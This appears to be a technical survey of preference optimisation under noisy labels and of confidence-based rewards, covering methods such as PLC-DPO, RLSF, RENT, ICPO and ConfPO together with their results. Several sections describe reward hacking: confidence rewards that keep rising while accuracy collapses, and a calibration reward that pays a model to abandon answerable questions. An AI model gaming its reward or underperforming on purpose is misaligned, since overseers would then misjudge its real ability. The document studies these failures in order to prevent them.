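With added noise, PLC-DPO and ROPO performed about equally well. They differed mainly on Nectar's original labels, where PLC-DPO matched DPO and ROPO lost badly to it. A reward model judged these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged models trained on UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO and ROPO were again almost level on 200 AlpacaEval prompts, scoring 56.8% and 56.5% against DPO. On the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO scored 61.3% and ROPO 55.0%, but its 80 prompts are too few to settle which method is better.

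### Using another model's confidence

Confidence from a separate model avoids the circularity of judging labels by the policy they are training. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small model on a portion of the human labels, usually 30%, and use it to label the remaining pairs. If the small model gives its preferred response a probability p of winning, they multiply the pair's loss by

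$$C = 2p - 1$$

A pair at 50% confidence has no influence, one at 75% has a weight of 0.5, and one at 95% has a weight of 0.9. This method is called confidence-weighted preference optimisation.

At the start of training, when every margin is 0, this weighting gives the same update as conservative DPO with ε = 1 − p. After that, for a pair at 75%, conservative DPO would stop at a margin of 1.10, whereas the weighted loss keeps widening the margin at half the unweighted rate. A weight on a single pair slows how fast the policy learns the label, but the loss still falls as the margin grows.

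The evidence for the weights is good, though it comes from single runs. With Qwen models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, weights from 0 to 1 produced a policy that beat its supervised starting point on 72.7% of prompts, according to a reward model, compared with 69.4% for weights from 0.5 to 1. Across six comparisons, the win rate averaged 72.3% when all the pairs were weighted and 68.5% when only the 30% with the highest confidence were kept, so pairs with middling confidence were evidently worth keeping.

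Afzali and colleagues' more striking result, that this beats training on human labels, is harder to interpret. The small models agreed with only about 64% of the human labels on the combined data. The researchers also compared each policy with its own starting model, and a worse starting model is easier to beat. One starting model had learned from the responses that people chose, and the other from those that the small model chose.

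*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each preference pair by the reliability of its two answers, estimated from the generating model's probabilities or from how often it repeats similar answers. GPT-4o rated the resulting models 0.3 to 1.6 points higher out of 100 than models from ordinary training. However, a label can be reliable even when one of the answers is not. For example, annotators will easily choose a correct answer over a blunder the model rarely makes.

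A weight of this kind also can't undo the effect of flips on a pair's best margin. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, show why. Let q be the share of labels that favour the first response, g₁ the weight on those labels and g₂ the weight on labels that favour the second. The weighted DPO loss is smallest at

$$m^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g_1}{g_2}$$

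A weight that depends only on the prompt and the answers is the same for both labels, so the second term is zero. It can make cleaner pairs count for more, but flipped labels still shrink the margin on each pair. Restoring a 90% preference that noise has reduced to 74% requires giving labels that favour the better response 3.2 times the weight of labels that favour the worse one. Qu and colleagues train a small network to set such weights, rewarding it when the policy ranks two responses the same way after the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back.

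### Wrong, hard or contested?

The main objection to all these methods is that a doubtful label may still be correct. A label can contradict the policy's ranking, or another model can have low confidence in it, for several reasons that call for different treatment.

| Why the label looks doubtful | What the margin should do |
| --- | --- |
| The annotator picked the worse response | Grow in the opposite direction |
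| The responses are about equally good | Stay near zero |
| Readers are divided | Settle at the value that fits the split |
| The label is right, but the policy has yet to learn why | Grow as usual |

The policy has the most to learn from the last kind of pair. DPO gives these pairs a large weight for this reason, and methods that discount labels contradicting the policy remove that weight. For example, if a model has learned a common medical myth, a correct label against the myth looks just like a flipped one.

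ROPO's heavy loss on Nectar's original labels is consistent with this, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. ROPO also won only 31% of comparisons with DPO on HH-Golden, another relatively clean data set. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found a similar disadvantage for Dr. DPO in a task where a model turned instructions about prioritising health workers into reward functions. Without added noise, DPO scored 55.0 and Dr. DPO scored 40.0, but at a low noise level DPO fell to 45.0 and Dr. DPO rose to 54.8.

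PLC-DPO did better on clean data, but its test for flips can also misclassify a hard pair as mislabelled. Because the method subtracts the average margin, a pair can look flipped even when the policy agrees with its label. If the average margin is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a hard pair with a margin of +0.5 has z = −1.5. With equal starting weights and both temperatures at 1, its flip weight is 91%.

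Cho and colleagues measured how well the flip weight identifies reversed labels. After they reversed 20% of the labels, the average flip weight was 0.47 on the reversed pairs and 0.20 on the others. Since the others were four times as numerous, they received about 62% of the total flip weight. Some of their labels were probably already wrong. On clean held-out pairs from the same source, a separate reward model disagreed with 23% of the labels, and the flip weight predicted these disagreements fairly well. But that reward model was also the judge in the main experiments, so its agreement with the flip weight is not independent evidence that the labels were wrong.

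The tie weight is meant to protect contested pairs, but it is barely higher for them than for unanimous ones. On MultiPref, where several people judged each pair, the weight averaged 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs on which people disagreed and 0.100 for pairs that most people called a tie. These differences are statistically clear but far too small to change training much. This fits the earlier finding that reward models give disputed and undisputed pairs similar reward gaps.

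A loss that favours the majority this strongly puts minority views at particular risk. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a blunt answer, 40% prefer a gentle one, and every label is correct. Given many labels, DPO learns a 60% probability that the blunt answer is preferred, while ROPO with α = 14 learns about 88%. Liang and colleagues keep part of the DPO loss partly to avoid discriminating against minorities, but at this setting that part preserves little of the split.

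The evidence for filtering comes from real data as well as from artificially flipped labels. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) introduces Hölder-DPO, which detects likely mislabelled pairs, and reports that removing them from widely used data sets significantly improved several alignment methods. This is evidence that the discarded pairs did more harm than good overall. However, results could improve on average and still get worse for the people whose preferences were in those pairs.

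Extra votes can separate mistakes from disagreement more directly. With enough votes, a developer can replace the single label with the share of votes for each response, which amounts to conservative DPO with a different ε for each pair. A 60–40 split then leads to a margin of 0.41, and the policy reflects the minority preference in proportion to its share of the votes. Confidence weighting would give the same pair a weight of 0.2 but would keep widening the margin in favour of the blunt answer.

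A few votes can leave doubt about whether a pair has a clear answer. If annotators independently make mistakes 20% of the time, five of them will split three to two on about 26% of pairs with a clear answer, and on about 63% of pairs where readers are evenly divided. To limit the cost, developers can collect extra votes only for pairs that the policy or another model flags as doubtful. If a large majority then disagrees with the original label, developers have good reason to reverse it. If the votes remain split, they have reason to train on the proportion of votes for each response.

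## What happens when the policy's own confidence is the reward?

Reversing or down-weighting doubtful labels still leaves training dependent on labels. A more radical approach uses no labels and rewards the policy for responses in which it is confident. With no annotators, training cannot inherit their mistakes, and the policy has no model of their preferences to exploit. This approach is most appealing for problems that few people can solve, where reliable answers are scarce and expensive.

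The approach assumes that the policy is right more often when it is confident. If so, confidence can pick out the better responses. But training changes the same probabilities that determine the reward, so the reward can rise simply because the policy becomes surer of the answers it already gives. (This is less of a danger when policy confidence only weights single tokens and another signal decides which responses to favour.)

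### Turning confidence into preference pairs

Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF) still uses preference pairs but replaces the annotator. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) use a frozen copy of the model to generate ten responses to each prompt. They start one response from each of the ten most likely first tokens, then continue it with the most likely token at every step. Different first tokens tend to lead to different lines of reasoning.

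They then find the final answer in each response by appending the words "So the answer is", letting the model finish the sentence, and searching the response for the same answer. The confidence score is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, averaged over the M tokens of the answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(p_i^{\text{first}} - p_i^{\text{second}}\big)$$

Suppose the top two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05 for the first token of a two-token answer, and 0.70 and 0.20 for the second. The gaps are 0.85 and 0.50, and their mean, c, is 0.675. The gap is more informative than the top probability alone, because a top probability of 0.60 reflects less confidence when the runner-up has 0.39 than when it has much less. The score excludes the reasoning before the answer, so it does not directly penalise a long derivation.

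Finally, RLSF ranks the ten responses by c and forms pairs in which the more confident response is the chosen one. One version trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on these pairs and then runs PPO with it. This reintroduces a learned reward, which may have errors of its own. The other version applies DPO to the pairs.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on two sets of arithmetic word problems. All figures are percentages.

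| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calibration error | MultiArith accuracy | MultiArith calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 53.7 | 42.9 | 79.4 | 20.8 |
| Starting model, most confident of ten responses | 58.5 | 41.5 | 77.8 | 22.2 |
| RLSF with PPO | 58.6 | 41.9 | 78.1 | 18.4 |
| RLSF with DPO | 50.7 | 38.2 | 71.6 | 25.1 |
| PPO with a reward model trained on human preferences | 46.8 | 51.2 | 74.1 | 23.2 |

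With PPO, accuracy rose by about five points on GSM8K and fell slightly on MultiArith. With DPO, it fell on both. The PPO version performed about as well as generating ten responses to every question and keeping the most confident one, but it needs only one response per question after training.

The calibration results are also mixed. A model that was always 100% confident and right on 58.6% of questions would have a calibration error of 41.4%, so the PPO version's 41.9% on GSM8K is no better than always being 100% confident. Its small improvement over the starting model came with its higher accuracy. On MultiArith, always being 100% confident would give an error of 21.9%, and the PPO version's error was lower. The DPO version had the best calibration on GSM8K and the worst on MultiArith.

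RLSF helped more on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, where PPO raised the accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 54.5% to 61.1% and cut its calibration error from 25.1% to 19.6%. DPO raised accuracy to 59.8% but increased calibration error to 30.9%. Across the six combinations of model and test, PPO improved calibration in four and DPO worsened it in five. DPO may calibrate worse because ranking discards the size of the confidence gap, so it keeps widening the margin even between responses that scored 0.85 and 0.84, while the reward model used with PPO can average over many such pairs.

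Labels produced without annotators still contain errors. On comparisons of maths answers, the reward models trained on self-ranked pairs matched human labels 76% and 81% of the time, compared with 97% for a model trained on human preferences. The errors are also unlikely to be random, because a model that assigns high confidence to a misconception will always rank responses containing it first.

### Rewarding probability or low entropy directly

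Reinforcement learning via self-confidence (RLSC) skips the pairs. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, train the policy to increase the probability that two independent responses to a prompt are identical:

$$F = \sum_y \pi(y|x)^2$$

F is 0.52 for a 60/40 split between two responses and reaches its maximum of 1 when the policy always gives the same response. In training, each sampled response gets a weight equal to its probability.

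Rewarding a response's probability favours short responses, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 50-token response has a probability of 7.7% and a 100-token response 0.6%. Li and colleagues observed shorter answers after training and count this as a benefit.

They also use a smoothed version that adds a constant, such as 0.1, to every weight. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 500-token response has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹², so its weight is almost entirely the constant. Long responses therefore all get nearly the same weight, however confident the policy is in each.

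Training took only 10 or 20 steps, with 16 responses to each of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME 2024 itself. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also improved on most tests but fell from 19.2% to 15.8% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. Such large gains from so little training do not necessarily mean the model reasons better. Li and colleagues report that the original model often failed to function properly in their evaluation, so training may partly have taught it to finish with a readable answer.

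Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for this effect in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Their method, RENT, uses GRPO with a reward equal to the negative entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, averaged over the response. Averaging removes the preference for short responses. They compared RENT with a reward for putting the answer in the right format, a random reward of 0 or 1, and a reward for giving the most common answer in the group. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy in percent.

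| Reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 90.6 | 11.0 | 50.2 |
| Random | 91.0 | 15.6 | 52.8 |
| Correct format | 91.3 | 15.6 | 52.8 |
| Most common answer | 93.3 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Low entropy | 91.1 | 27.0 | 57.7 |

A random reward produced about a third of RENT's average gain. The rest seems to come from rewarding confidence, but RENT's entire lead over the majority reward comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The team also trained on the test questions, without their answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward with three of the six models and lost with the other three. Its only large win was with Mistral-7B, at 49.2% to 39.3%.

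The format problem may also affect the RLSF result. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.6% on GSM8K here, while the RLSF experiment started from a Qwen 2.5 7B model that scored 53.7%. The two models had different fine-tuning, but a gap this large suggests that RLSF's starting model lost many points to unreadable or unfinished answers. The RLSF experiment did not compare against a format reward, so we can't tell how much of its gain came from fixing those answers.

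### Why confidence rewards sharpen the policy

The formula for the optimal policy shows what a confidence reward can achieve. Suppose the reward for a response is its log-probability under the frozen reference policy. Then

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.5 the power is 3. If the reference policy gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, cubing them gives 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to 77% and 23%. At β = 0.1 the power is 11, and the split becomes 99% to 1%. The calculation is the same whichever answer is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this effect sharpening and show that a wide range of confidence rewards produce it.

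Sharpening can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten questions with two options each, and gives its preferred option 60% of the time. If the preferred option is right on seven questions, the model's sampled answers are right 54% of the time. Complete sharpening raises this to 70%, because the model then always gives its preferred option. The developer could have got the same 70% before sharpening by always taking the model's most likely answer. Calibration gets worse, because the model's confidence in its preferred answers rises from 60% to 100% while they are still right only 70% of the time.

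When the policy writes out its reasoning, sharpening can also change which answer is most likely. Suppose six possible responses reach answer A, each with a probability of 10%, and two reach answer B, each with a probability of 20%. A leads by 60% to 40%. Cubing the eight probabilities and renormalising gives B 73%, because the two most likely responses both reach B. A reward for the most common answer would favour A. The choice of confidence measure can therefore decide which answer wins, and neither measure depends on whether that answer is correct.

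The 77/23 result also depends on keeping the reward frozen. Most of these methods calculate confidence from the current policy, so the reward grows as the policy sharpens. If the reward is log π instead of log π_ref, the KL-regularised objective becomes

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

If β is below 1, both terms are largest when the policy always gives the reference policy's most likely response, so the 60/40 split at β = 0.5 becomes 100/0. The policy would keep some randomness only if β were above 1, a far stronger penalty than developers normally use.

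RLSF is less prone to this runaway effect because it scores all the responses once with a frozen model. Van Niekerk and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure over several rounds, but warn that this could make the policy highly confident in responses that people do not want.

### From sharpening to collapse

In He and colleagues' experiments, accuracy eventually fell, whereas sharpening alone would have made it level off once the policy always gave its preferred answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a large set of maths problems, rewarding each response that matched the most common answer in its group. At first this worked as well as training on the correct answers, and sometimes better. As training continued, the reward kept rising while accuracy on three competition benchmarks declined, a case of overoptimisation without a learned reward model.

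The team then tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses per problem for five different confidence rewards. These choices changed how soon accuracy fell, but it eventually fell under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

How a policy failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response, as in RLSC, led to overly brief answers. Rewarding low average entropy, as in RENT, led to repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Policies degraded more slowly when the reward was the majority vote or self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from giving every token equal probability. He and colleagues did not test RLSF. Its score covers only the answer's tokens, so padding or shortening the reasoning would not by itself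 raise it.

They also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its answer was right. The other three answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In a further test, though, training on single problems that the model mostly got wrong corrected its answers to two unseen problems. The sharpening had carried over to problems where the model's confidence was a more reliable sign of a correct answer. A confidence reward can therefore improve results on a test set even while it reinforces mistakes on the training problems.

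### A threshold in the number of problems

He et al. found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Ding explains this difference in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (October 2026) with a simulation of problems that share a parameter.

Each of N simulated problems has two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of answering plus on problem i are

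$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ sets how strongly v affects each answer. In a language model, v could stand for a general habit, such as a bias towards short answers or a favourite number. Training samples three answers to a problem and rewards those that match the majority.

Each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from every problem. Adding problems therefore slows the sharpening of each one but not the growth of a shared bias. If individual answers take long enough to settle, a small random imbalance in v can grow until it overrides them. The critical number of problems is roughly

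$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}$$

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and G is larger when the policy starts out less certain.

In one setting, where λ was 0.1 and the policy initially gave its preferred answer to each problem a probability of 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. In runs that collapsed, the self-assessed reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to chance (50%), because the policy gave the same answer to every problem. Simulated policies that started with more than 79% on their preferred answers never collapsed.

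Ding also trained a small Transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Collapse again became more common as the number of problems grew. To remove the shared bias, Ding built a version of the network whose answer reversed whenever the two halves of the input were swapped. That version never collapsed, and adding a shared bias back made it collapse again. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the formula's predictions were unreliable. In one setting where the formula implied no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

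Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so 536 is no guide to how many problems a developer can safely use. The reward was also agreement between answers, not token probability. The results are still relevant to monitoring, because they show that a model can collapse even when its answers are varied. A bonus for keeping the two answers equally common stopped the Transformer from giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned an arbitrary rule that happened to give both answers equally often.

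### Favouring correct answers that the policy found unlikely

Rewarding correct answers can also make a policy overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems whose answers a program could check. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. On AIME 2024, the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

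Without a term that rewards entropy, any mixture of correct responses earns the maximum reward. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they argue that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Training can still narrow the policy, because correct responses that the policy already produces often get more of the updates.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to counter this narrowing in *ICPO*, which uses policy confidence in the opposite direction from RLSC and RENT. It keeps a reward from an outside check and adds a bonus for responses that the policy found less likely. For each response in a GRPO group, let q be the average probability of its tokens. The bonus score of response k is

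$$S_k = \delta\left[\;\sum_{j:\;q_j > q_k}\frac{\log q_j}{\log q_k} \;-\; \log q_{\max}\right]$$

where δ is a scaling factor and q_max belongs to the likeliest response. With three responses at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the scores are 0.77δ, 0.40δ and 0.11δ, so the least likely response gets the most.

The outside check keeps this from rewarding nonsense. A response's basic reward R is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format, and the final reward is

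$$R + \omega\,\min\!\left(S_k,\; \frac{|R|}{\tau}\right)$$

where ω sets the weight of the bonus and τ its cap. A response with no basic reward can get no bonus, and one that earns only the format credit has a cap ten times lower than a fully correct one. The weight ω rises over the first 40% of training and then declines, because by the later stages the remaining unlikely responses are more often just noise.

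With Qwen2.5-7B, ICPO averaged 57.2% on four general benchmarks and 51.9% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 54.7% and 49.7% for ordinary GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B gained about as much. A small Gemma model gained 1.4 points on the general benchmarks and nothing on maths. The policy's entropy also stayed steadier under ICPO than under GRPO.

Wang and colleagues made the test harder by keeping only prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. GRPO learns little from such groups, because equal rewards cancel when it subtracts the group's mean. After this training, GRPO scored 56.2% on MATH500 and ICPO scored 68.5%. In all-wrong groups, though, any bonus can only favour an unlikely wrong answer over a likely one, so ICPO still depends on the groups that contain correct answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ICPO promotes unlikely mistakes, and so fails, if the outside reward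 is completely wrong.

### When reward models prefer confident wording

A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by adding "I am 90% sure" to an answer. Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. At β = 0.1, even a 0.3-point preference for confident wording would multiply the optimal policy's odds of using it by about 20.

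Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. The first adds confidence statements to the reward model's training pairs, so that high confidence counts in favour of a good response and against a bad one. The second keeps the existing reward model and adjusts its scores during PPO, so that stating high confidence raises the reward of a response that scores above the running average and lowers the reward of one that scores below it. The second correction still relies on the reward model to recognise good responses, so it would reward confidence in a bad response that the reward model mistakenly scores above average.

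### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

If a program can check the answers, a developer can reward calibration directly, but a badly designed reward can reward the model for getting a question wrong on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues analyse this problem in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026). The model they study gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1.

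One common design combines a reward for correctness with the Brier score. A correct answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc², where k is the weight on calibration. If the model has a probability p of being right, its best choice is to state c = p, and its expected reward is then

$$p - k\,p\,(1-p)$$

With k = 1 this equals p², which rises with p, so the model always gains by trying to answer correctly. With k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. If the model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while writing "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. The model therefore gets a higher reward for giving up, and its confidence looks perfectly calibrated when it does.

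Tan and colleagues prove which rewards avoid this. Honest confidence must maximise the expected reward, and a correct answer must never earn less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Under the Brier design, a correct answer given with confidence c earns 1 − k + 2kc more than a wrong one. As c approaches 0, this difference stays non-negative only if k is at most 1.

They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards. The table shows percentage accuracy on the easy questions in DeepMath, a maths data set, and on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions about source texts, with two of the sources removed at random.

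| Reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 53.1 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 1 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 2 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Both hackable rewards destroyed accuracy on DeepMath. On HotpotQA-Modified, the Brier reward with k = 2 cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up mainly where it expects to fail. A developer could easily miss such selective failures if average accuracy rose during training. The same Brier reward left accuracy almost unchanged on BigMath, another maths data set, so the incentive does not always take effect.

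Even when a reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, improving calibration can still reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that an earlier method with a Brier-based reward improved calibration but had lower accuracy than GRPO on AIME 2024. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals. If a policy is overconfident, but more confident in its correct responses than in its incorrect ones, an update that improves accuracy tends to make it more confident, while an update that improves calibration tends to make it less confident.

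Their own method, DCPO, trains the two goals on separate tokens. The model first writes its reasoning and answer, then states its confidence. Only correctness affects the update to the reasoning tokens, so a deliberately wrong answer brings no reward there. The confidence tokens get a separate reward for matching both the correctness of that answer and the share of correct answers in the group, which is steadier than a single right or wrong result. Across five maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained this way matched GRPO's accuracy and beat the Brier-based method by 4.3%, while its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

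## How can confidence set the weight of individual tokens?

DCPO could train accuracy and calibration on separate tokens because the model always wrote its answer before its confidence. Preference pairs rarely have such a clear boundary. One label covers two whole responses, although the preference may depend on only a few tokens.

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, give an example in which the prompt asks for the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order, and for the first number in the new order. The chosen response lists 99, 22, 13, 5 and 1, and answers 99. The rejected response lists 22, 13, 99, 5 and 1, and answers 1. Both introduce the answer with the phrase "first number in the new arrangement is". DPO pushes this phrase up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, although it is equally suitable in both. (The words that open both responses cause no such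 trouble. They have the same context in each, so their terms in the DPO margin cancel exactly.)

### The token-weighted loss

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Token-weighted DPO gives each term in this sum a weight w:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m_w), \qquad m_w = \beta\sum_{t} w^c_t\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{c,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{c,t})} - \beta\sum_{t} w^r_t\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{r,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{r,t})}$$

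Each probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Training usually treats the weights as constants, so doubling a token's weight doubles its contribution to the update for a given margin. DPO is the case where every weight is 1. If every weight is 0.5, the loss is DPO with β halved, so a fair test compares a weighting rule with equal weights that have the same average.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, derive this loss from a reinforcement learning objective that applies the same weights to the KL penalty on each token. A heavier weight therefore means both a larger initial update and a stricter penalty, so the token's log-ratio changes faster at first but does not need to change as much. Suppose two responses differ in one token each, and fitting the data requires a margin of 2.20. At β = 0.1, the difference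 between the two log-ratios must reach 22 if the weights are 1. If the weights are 4, the initial update is four times as large, and the difference needs to reach only 5.5.

The derivation is approximate. DPO relies on the log-ratio of two probability distributions over responses. When tokens have different weights, the products of the weighted token probabilities no longer add up to 1 across responses, and the policy that solves the original objective no longer has a simple formula. Huang and colleagues call their solution near-optimal for this reason. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) describes its weighted loss as a surrogate, whose effect on the gradient is clear but whose link to the KL-regularised objective is loose.

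### ConfPO: training only on unlikely tokens

ConfPO sets each weight from the policy's own confidence. It builds on SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that has no reference policy. SimPO replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, and asks the chosen response to win by a target margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x) - \gamma\right)$$

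Without a reference policy, the loss has no KL penalty, and β only scales the reward. Dividing by the length reduces DPO's bias towards long responses.

ConfPO uses the same loss but averages over a subset S of each response's tokens. A token belongs to S if its probability is no higher than the average token probability in that response:

$$S = \left\{t:\ \pi_\theta(y_t) \le \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i}\pi_\theta(y_i)\right\}, \qquad \text{reward} = \frac{\beta}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

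Suppose a response consisted only of the last four words of the rejected answer, "new arrangement is 1", with probabilities of 0.95, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.08. Only the wrong answer, "1", falls below their average of 0.75, so ConfPO would train only on that token. In the full example, it can also select the first digit of "22", where the rejected list goes wrong. It tends to skip the second digit, which is easy to predict from the first.

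In the experiments, ConfPO selected about 40% of tokens at the start of training and 45% to 49% by the end. The selection changes as the policy changes. A token in the chosen response is no longer selected once its probability rises above the average, while a token in the rejected response usually remains selected because training makes it less likely.

### Why unlikely tokens have larger gradients

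A language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts these logits into probabilities. If the token in the response has probability p, the gradient of log p is 1 − p on that token's logit and minus the probability of each other token on its own logit. The absolute values add up to

$$(1-p) + \sum_{\text{other tokens}} p_j = 2(1-p)$$

This total is only 0.02 for a token with a probability of 0.99, because the model already predicts the token almost perfectly and has little left to change. It is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 1.9 for a probability of 0.05.

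Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in the gradients on the model's weights. They write the gradient of log π as the gradient of π divided by π, and show that the denominator accounts for most of the variation. The calculation on the logits shows that the gradient levels off as the probability approaches zero, because the numerator shrinks too.

Unlikely tokens already dominate the gradient in ordinary preference training. Suppose a response has 60 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each and 40 with a probability of 0.4 each. The 40 unlikely tokens contribute 95% of the summed gradient sizes on the logits. Dropping the other 60 removes little of that total, but it also means averaging over 40 tokens instead of 100, which multiplies the coefficient on each remaining token by 2.5. Some of ConfPO's effect could come from this rescaling.

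A control experiment suggests that the choice of tokens matters as well. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Base had a length-corrected win rate of 28.9% with ConfPO, 27.1% with SimPO, and 23.3% when Yoon and colleagues randomly selected the same share of tokens as ConfPO. Training only on likely tokens brought no improvement or made the model worse, even though the policy learned to separate the chosen and rejected responses on those tokens. But a large gradient shows only that the model predicts a token poorly, so rare names and typing errors have large gradients whether or not they influenced the annotator.

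### What ConfPO gained

Yoon and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Model | Length-corrected, SimPO | ConfPO | Uncorrected, SimPO | ConfPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | ConfPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Base | 27.1 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 26.7 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
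| Mistral-Instruct | 37.0 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 38.4 | 21.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-Base | 27.0 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 32.7 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 48.8 | 49.1 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 32.6 | 32.8 |

ConfPO is ahead in all twelve comparisons, but most of the gains are small. The paper reports a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for the AlpacaEval win rates. The largest gain, 7 points for Llama-3-Base, came with answers that were 52% longer, and only 1.3 points remain after the length correction. The Arena-Hard gains are hard to judge because the paper prints the same confidence interval, 15.1% to 18.0%, for ConfPO on all four models. That interval can't be right for a score of 32.8%. The paper also searched over β and γ for ConfPO, but used the settings from the original SimPO paper for SimPO.

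A version for DPO keeps the reference policy and sums the log-ratios over the selected tokens. It raised the length-corrected win rate from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral-Base and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama-3-Base. These gains are larger than those with SimPO, and they show that the idea does not depend on SimPO. But the baseline DPO scores came from models that another team had already trained, and this version had no random-token control.

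To study overoptimisation, Yoon and colleagues trained Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Base many times with different settings and plotted each model's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model. ConfPO had a higher win rate than SimPO at the same KL divergence. They conclude that ConfPO uses the KL budget more efficiently because it makes no needless changes to predictable tokens.

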